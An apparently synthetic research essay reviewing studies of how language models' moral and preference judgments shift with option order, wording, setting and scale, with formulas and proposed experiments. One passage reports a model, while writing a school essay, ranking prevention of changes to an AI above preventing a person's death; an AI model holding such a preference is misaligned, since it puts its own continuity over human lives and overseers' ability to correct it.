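Most of the models below 34 billion parameters that Moore and colleagues tested, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, were biased by the order of the options, while the larger ones were not. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also found that order effects became rarer as models grew, but that they still occurred in the leading models of the time.

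Mazeika and colleagues also questioned whether an order effect is a real inconsistency. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A whichever prize that was. With $10,000 on offer it always took the money, and with $1,000 it always took the car. They concluded that the model picks A when it has to choose between options it is indifferent to. In support, they found that averaging the answers from both orders made a model's other choices easier to predict.

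It is reasonable to interpret the car example as indifference. But people usually ask a model a moral question only once, with the options in one order, and they get a definite answer whether or not the model is indifferent.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found a stronger position bias in a larger Llama model than in a smaller one. They gave 20 models two tasks at a time and made them start on the one they chose. Some tasks were questions from the website Quora, and others were professional assignments from a benchmark called GDPval. On GDPval, the odds that Llama 3.3 70B chose the first task when it otherwise preferred neither task were 257 to 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, they were about 11 to 1. The larger model also had the stronger position bias on Quora questions.

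That is the opposite of the trend in the other two studies, but the two Llama models come from different releases, and choosing a task isn't a moral judgment. Training may matter more than size here. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly preferred whichever GDPval task came second, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, preferred the first. Models that thought before choosing had much smaller position biases on average. In the moral stories that Huang and colleagues used, the preference for the second proposition was small, about 5 points above an even split.

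### Why fewer cycles are not enough

Mazeika and colleagues are best known for the broader claim that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Cycles became rarer as models' MMLU scores rose, and made up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models. Wang and colleagues found a similar trend on the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles.

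It would be easy to conclude that more capable models have steadier values. But counting cycles tests something narrower. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes and answers each pair according to that ranking, except for independent slips with probability ε. A cycle appears if the only slip is on the top and bottom outcomes, or if the model slips on both of the other pairs but not on that one. The probability of a cycle is therefore

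ε(1 − ε)² + ε²(1 − ε) = ε(1 − ε).

If ε is the probability that a choice goes against the model's ranking, random choices (ε = 0.5) produce cycles 25% of the time. A cycle rate of 1% means that ε is also about 1%, so the model nearly always follows some ranking.

A model whose preferences contain no cycles under any one description can still change its ranking when the description changes. For example, it might rank three outcomes X, Y, Z under one description and Z, Y, X under another, which would reverse its answer to every pairwise comparison.

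Neither study directly tests whether value judgments become steadier under reframing as models grow. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the two option orders before analysing preferences, so a choice that depended on order counted as indifference. The checks they describe as framing variations only reworded the request, for example by asking which option the model would select instead of which it prefers. Preferences stayed very similar in those checks, and when the researchers changed the option labels, translated the questions or added unrelated programming text. The checks covered GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so they don't show whether stability increases with size.

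Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of the two tasks but did not correct for position when they counted cycles. A model that always picked the first task would therefore appear to choose at random and produce cycles a quarter of the time, so some of the apparent gain in coherence could be a decline in position bias. When the researchers excluded the models with the strongest position biases, the correlation between cycles and capability weakened only to −0.60 on Quora questions. On GDPval tasks it was −0.25, which is not distinguishable from zero with 13 models. They reply that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is fair, but a model could lose its position bias and still choose differently when someone describes the options differently.

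More coherent preferences might still indirectly make value judgments steadier under reframing. Both studies found that preferences also become stronger with capability, and a strong preference can hold under a reframing that would reverse a weak one, as with the truth margins in the research on sycophancy. This helps only if the effect of reframing does not also grow.

### The setting

Models' preferences change when the question is part of a task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare countries on traits such as having cooler people or being more democratic. The models made the same comparisons with no stated purpose and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

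On Llama 3.3 70B, 37% of the comparisons between two settings showed a significant change in preferences. Paraphrasing produced a significant change in 10% of comparisons, and changing the randomness of the model's sampling did so in 5%, which is what chance alone would produce. These figures count detectable changes, not their size, but the setting clearly mattered more than the wording.

The researchers then repeated part of Mazeika and colleagues' work with 50 outcomes. The overall ranking was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but finer comparisons were not. Utility scores can be converted into exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was about 2.5 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay,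 it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one person's death for six of the seven world regions where that person might live. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three settings.

Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to the setting increases with capability, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most significant changes and Llama 3.1 8B the fewest. The two Llama models are the closest they come to a comparison of sizes, and their results are less clear:

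| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Country comparisons with a significant change | 15 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Outcome comparisons with a significant change in rank | 12.0% | 17.4% |
| Average change in an outcome's rank | 2.7 places | 1.5 places |

The larger model had more statistically significant changes, but its rankings moved less. If its answers vary less from one run to the next, the same test can detect smaller shifts. Counting significant results could therefore make a steadier model look more sensitive to reframing.

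Some of these changes may not be inconsistencies. Someone writing a Reddit post may choose an example that suits its readers, and a model may do the same without changing what it would recommend. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate changes in preferences from guesses about what the user expects. Suiting the audience is a good reason to change which country has "better vibes" but a much weaker reason to change how much a human life is worth.

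### Where size helps

Only omission bias declines consistently with size across several model families. The larger model showed less of it in each of three families and under five different prompts, although all the models still contradicted themselves. Action bias did not decline consistently in the same comparisons, so it is the clearest case of an inconsistency that size does not reliably reduce.

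The effect of option order appears to shrink with scale in multiple-choice questions about values, but to grow between two Llama models choosing tasks. Whether changing the setting affects larger models less depends on whether one counts detectable changes or measures how far the rankings move, and the only two models that come close to a matched pair belong to different releases.

None of these studies cleanly compares how models of different sizes within a family respond to paraphrased and negated questions. Some leading models keep their judgments under both changes, but smaller models from the same families might do so too. Mazeika and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but they reported preference cycles against MMLU scores and ran their rewording checks only on the two OpenAI models.

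## Where framing instability in value judgments falls under each explanation

Comparing model sizes can't show where framing instability comes from, because nearly all the models in those comparisons had been through post-training. The best evidence comes from four studies in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which tested people, assistants and a base model.

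### People, assistants and a base model

The first study compared 285 people from a representative US sample with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. Nine of its 22 problems set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought, and in these the models were more altruistic than the people. The other 13 set costs and benefits against moral rules, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. On these, the models had a stronger omission bias than the people. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this held whether or not acting meant breaking a rule.

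The second study, with 474 people, found the same omission bias and a separate yes-no bias. OMIT can't distinguish the two. An example in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* shows the difference. You are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? Answering no to both is a contradiction, but it doesn't show a preference for inaction, because the first "no" means staying and the second means leaving. Testing for omission bias requires changing the situation so that you are already sitting with your roommate when the call is due to start, and doing nothing means helping.

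Most of the models, unlike people, leaned towards "no". GPT-4o was the exception, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*.

The third study compared the models with 491 people on everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. Both biases appeared again in the models. 404 Media reports that the gap between the yes and no wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

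In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat model, and Centaur, which was trained further on data from psychology experiments. The chat model had strong omission and yes-no biases, and the other two did not. The researchers conclude that both biases probably come from fine-tuning models to be chatbots.

That conclusion rests on only one model family, and the base model may have shown no bias only because it could barely follow the questions. Centaur is some evidence against the second possibility, because it was fine-tuned on questions from experiments and still lacked the biases. So neither fine-tuning in general nor familiarity with the format seems to produce them.

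### What training rewards

Base training doesn't reward a model for giving the same verdict under two framings, and a contested dilemma has no correct answer that would make the verdicts agree without that reward.

Post-training usually doesn't supply the missing reward either, because raters judge answers to one prompt at a time. Suppose that, in the deer example, raters reward an answer by u more if it leads to euthanasia than if it spares the deer, and by c more if it leaves things as they are. In the version where the friend waits for instructions, "yes" earns u and "no" earns c. In the version where the friend will go ahead unless stopped, "yes" earns nothing and "no" earns u + c. The model therefore does best by answering no both times whenever

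c > |u|.

Each answer gets the higher reward for its own prompt, and no rater sees the contradiction. Maier made a similar point to Dolan about the method in general, saying that asking people how good a response seems is not enough to detect these biases.

If this explanation is right, larger base models should be no steadier than small ones, and the trend in assistants should depend on what their developers reward. Llama 3.1 fits this well. The fall in omission bias within the three OMIT families fits less well, unless developers rewarded consistency more in their larger models, and nothing suggests that they did.

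Cheung and colleagues' results and the apparently contradictory cross-tuning study, which traced biases mainly to the base model, can both be right if fine-tuning brings biases out and the base model influences which ones appear. Itzhak and colleagues asked why fine-tuned models differ from one another, while Cheung and colleagues used the Llama comparison to examine when a bias first shows.

The cross-tuning study also provides little evidence about the kind of training that Maier blames, because it fine-tuned models on example answers, not on raters' preferences between answers. Preference for the status quo, which is closely related to omission bias, was one of the biases that changed sign between random seeds. For omission bias and yes-no bias, I would put more weight on the Llama result, though repeating it on a few other model families would take little work and could easily change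 my assessment.

### A shallow cue or a stored context

Some framing effects are clearly shallow. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral verdicts were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

The yes-no bias might be equally shallow, but a single yes/no question can't show this. Answering "yes" to "Do you approve?" means choosing a word, a position among the options and a verdict at once. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the three by replacing "approve" with "oppose", reversing the order of the options, and using letters instead of "yes" and "no". Huang put 20 dilemmas to ten recent models in 23 configurations, for a total of 1.35 million trials.

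On a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values mean a pull towards "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking scored −0.91. The word itself accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21. The exact figures are uncertain because fewer than half of the planned sets of yes/no questions gave complete, readable answers for this model. GPT-5.6 Luna had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed when the options were letters, although its yes/no score of −0.08 looks like consistency.

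Even that hidden pull depended on the wording. Cheung and colleagues had swapped only one verb. When Huang reworded the whole question, Luna's pull fell to 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

If these are shallow cues, larger models should outgrow them. Huang found no such trend by release date or scale, although product tiers are only a rough guide to size. When the models stated a decision in their own words and another model classified it, the results had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' ratings of the same options on numerical scales. This is better evidence for the shallow-cue account, because the judgment was fairly stable and the required answer format distorted it.

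That experiment never changed the stories, so it doesn't cover changes in how someone tells them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, edited 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum and asked four models who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking the same question again. Retelling the post from a different point of view flipped 24.3%.

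The retellings changed more words than the trivial edits did, which could explain part of the difference. But they also removed the forum's vocabulary, which suggests that models may tie values to the contexts in which they learned them. A post in the forum's style might lead a model to assign blame as the forum does, while a neutral third-person account might lead it to answer more like an ethics textbook. When the models received only the post, with no request for a verdict, the share of replies that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. This explanation remains a conjecture because nobody has traced such differences to particular training text.

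Framing instability resembles the reversal curse only in part. A model may store a fact and its reverse as separate entries, and it could likewise store separate verdicts for separate contexts, with nothing to make them agree. More scale would then add verdicts without reconciling them. But in the reversal curse, a model that has learned a fact in one direction fails to retrieve it in the other, whereas a model that gives opposite verdicts on the deer produces an answer each time, from a prompt that contains all the information it needs. The closest factual equivalent would be a model that names Canberra as Australia's capital in one context and Sydney in another.

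### Whether models flip where people flip

The imitation explanation predicts that models flip on the same dilemmas as people, by similar amounts and before any post-training. Models' omission bias runs in the same direction as people's but is stronger, and Llama's base model doesn't fit the prediction. Centaur is even harder to explain, because it learned from people's behaviour in experiments and so should imitate them better than the chat model does, yet the chat model had the stronger biases.

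People are less willing to push someone off a footbridge to save others than to divert a trolley with the same result. *A moral Turing test* found a similar difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas in two older models, both versions of GPT-3.5.

The yes-no bias looks like the clearest case of a bias that models didn't copy from people, who tend to agree with whatever a survey question asserts. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on questions about legal texts and concluded that in English they lean towards "no", even where "no" signals agreement.

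The published counts suggest instead that four of the five models leaned towards "yes" in the English data, as people do. A model that answers "yes" to "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" should answer "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so half of a coherent model's answers across the two questions should be "no". In fact, "no" made up 35–40% of the answers from four models and 51% from GPT-4o. Braun compared the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with how often the models had rejected the statement in a neutral format, but answering "no" to that question means accepting the statement. The lean towards "no" in moral dilemmas may therefore not extend to other kinds of question.

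Sauter and Schirmer (2026) compare models with people in more detail in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They altered moral dilemmas in three ways: stating the benefits of breaking a rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5–15 percentage points. So did 132 people who answered a subset of 20 scenarios.

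But people responded most to replacing strangers with family, which moved them by 12.2 points, while most models responded most to stating the benefits, which moved people by 8.3. For the best-matched model from each of six providers, the 18 correlations between the model's shifts and people's shifts across scenarios ranged from −0.12 to 0.61. Only three reached about 0.45, the level needed to distinguish a correlation from zero with 20 scenarios. Models generally shift in the same direction as people, but the scenarios where people change their minds are a poor guide to where a model will.

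### Near-indifference

The explanations so far cover why a framing influences a model's judgment. Whether that influence changes the answer also depends on how strongly the model already preferred one outcome.

Let d be the strength of that preference, positive for one outcome and negative for the other, and let a framing push it by b in either direction. The model compares d + b with zero in one version and d − b in the other, so its answer flips only if

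|d| < b.

With b = 0.5, a preference of 0.3 flips, because adding and subtracting b gives 0.8 and −0.2, which have different signs. A preference of 2 stays positive, at 2.5 and 1.5.

A model can therefore become steadier without becoming less sensitive to framing. Suppose its preferences across dilemmas follow a normal distribution centred on zero. With b fixed at 0.5, the model flips on 38% of the dilemmas if the standard deviation is 1, 20% if it is 2, and 10% if it is 4. On the same assumptions, the fall in omission bias from 49% to 11% between the two Llama models would require preferences nearly five times as strong relative to the push. We can't tell from the OMIT results whether the preferences grew, the push shrank, or both.

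Huang fitted a version of this model to real answers. The probability of choosing an option under each of two forms of a question is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s)),

where θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, which Huang measured separately with numerical ratings, m is the push from the form of the question, and s controls how sharply the answer depends on the stance. A small s gives nearly the same answer on every run, and a large one gives a mixture.

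Under the formula, a model could be called more decisive if its stances move further from zero or if s shrinks. When stances move further from zero, fewer dilemmas flip. When s shrinks, answers become more repeatable, but the more likely answer still flips on the same dilemmas, because s doesn't affect the sign of θ + m or θ − m. A model can therefore give the same answer each time a prompt is repeated and still change its answer when the prompt is reframed.

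As the formula predicts, the two forms of a question gave very different results when a model's stance was close to zero, or near a tie, and nearly identical results when it was far from zero. The number of dilemmas near a tie also affects how to interpret a model that looks unbiased. GPT-5.4 mini without thinking had 17 of its 18 dilemmas near a tie and still showed no clear push, which is good evidence that it was robust. Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas near a tie, and its average bias was small because two large pushes in opposite directions, one from the word and one from the position, largely cancelled out.

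Flips cluster in ambiguous dilemmas in other studies too. In the Reddit posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts of "no one at fault" flipped 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts against the other person. The more a model's verdict varied between repeated runs, the more often an edit flipped it. The correlations were 0.23 to 0.49 when they used separate runs for the two measurements, though the paper's abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71. In OMIT, average omission bias rose with the number of different response patterns that the five philosopher roles produced.

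Part of the Reddit correlation is unavoidable, though. If a model gives one verdict 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, two runs on the same unedited text disagree 48% of the time. Huang's evidence is stronger because it compares probabilities under the two forms instead of single answers.

Two findings count against the simplest version of this account. First, leading models were steady under paraphrase even on medical cases that split physicians, so human disagreement doesn't reliably identify the dilemmas on which a model is indifferent. Second, Sauter and Schirmer found that models with a low average willingness to break rules shifted by about as much as the others. Under this account they should have shifted less, because a push of 0.5 in log-odds raises a 50% chance of breaking a rule to 62%, but a 5% chance only to 8%. These are averages over many scenarios, though, and a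 model with a low average may still be nearly indifferent in many of them, so the result is a problem for the account but doesn't refute it.

Near-indifference is compatible with the other explanations of where the push comes from. It could explain why larger models flip less often when none of those explanations gives a reason for the push to shrink.

### Verdicts that ought to change

Some changed verdicts are reasonable. A person who wouldn't smuggle medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child, and many moral views allow this. Sauter and Schirmer's family versions change something that may matter morally, so a model whose verdict stayed the same would not obviously be better. Their vivid descriptions are harder to classify, since they might inform the reader about how bad the suffering is or only make the suffering harder to ignore.

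van Nuenen and Sachdeva draw a similar line between edits that preserve a dilemma and edits that add evidence. A narrator who admits "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" has given the model a reason to assign more blame. Adding that other people disapproved raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, which could be a sensible response to testimony or plain deference. Self-defence backfired. In one post, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea. When the closing question became "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. His confidence might say something about his attitude, but it doesn't change what he did.

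The principle that causing harm is worse than allowing it could justify omission bias, but a model that followed it would favour inaction whether "yes" or "no" meant inaction, and regardless of the order of reasoning the prompt asked for. Assistants often don't meet the first condition, and the large swings between OMIT prompts suggest that they don't meet the second. The yes-no bias has no similar justification, since no moral theory gives weight to whether "yes" or "no" means helping your roommate.

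### Experiments on which the explanations disagree

The most informative experiment would give paired dilemmas to base models of several sizes from one family, using worked examples so that even the small models understand the format. Researchers would record probabilities instead of single answers, and ask people the same questions. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Push from framing in larger base models | Dilemmas that flip most |
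|---|---|---|
| Training signal | No steady change | No clear prediction before post-training |
| Shallow cue | Smaller | Those with the strongest cue in the wording |
| Values tied to context | Unchanged or larger | Those that the training text treats differently in each context |
| Imitation | Closer to the human size | Those on which people flip |
| Near-indifference | No prediction | Those on which the model's own preference is weakest |

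Researchers could test whether assistants acquire their biases from raters by repeating the cross-tuning experiment with preference data. They would train two base models on the same comparisons between answers, once as collected and once with the reward for caution removed. If raters' preferences cause omission bias, it should shrink in both models without that reward. If the base model matters more, the two models should differ in bias whichever dataset is used.

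Researchers could use invented customs to test values, as they used invented facts to test the reversal curse. They could train a model on many stories in which a fictional people approve of felling a certain tree, and someone is always deciding whether to start. They could then test it on stories where the felling will go ahead unless someone stops it. If models tie values to the context in which they learned them, models of any size should fail to carry the approval over to the new stories. If the difficulty comes only from a shallow cue, larger models should carry it over more reliably. Human text contains nothing about the custom, so a model could not simply copy the answer.

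Testing the near-indifference explanation requires comparing a small and a large model on dilemmas where their preferences are equally strong. Huang's method already measures preference strength separately from the yes/no answer, but so far it has varied only the form of the question, not whether an outcome follows from acting or from doing nothing. If researchers varied that too, they could match dilemmas by preference strength and count how often each model's answer flips. If the larger model still flips less often, the framing effect itself must have become weaker. Otherwise, greater size has made the model's preferences stronger and left the framing effect intact.
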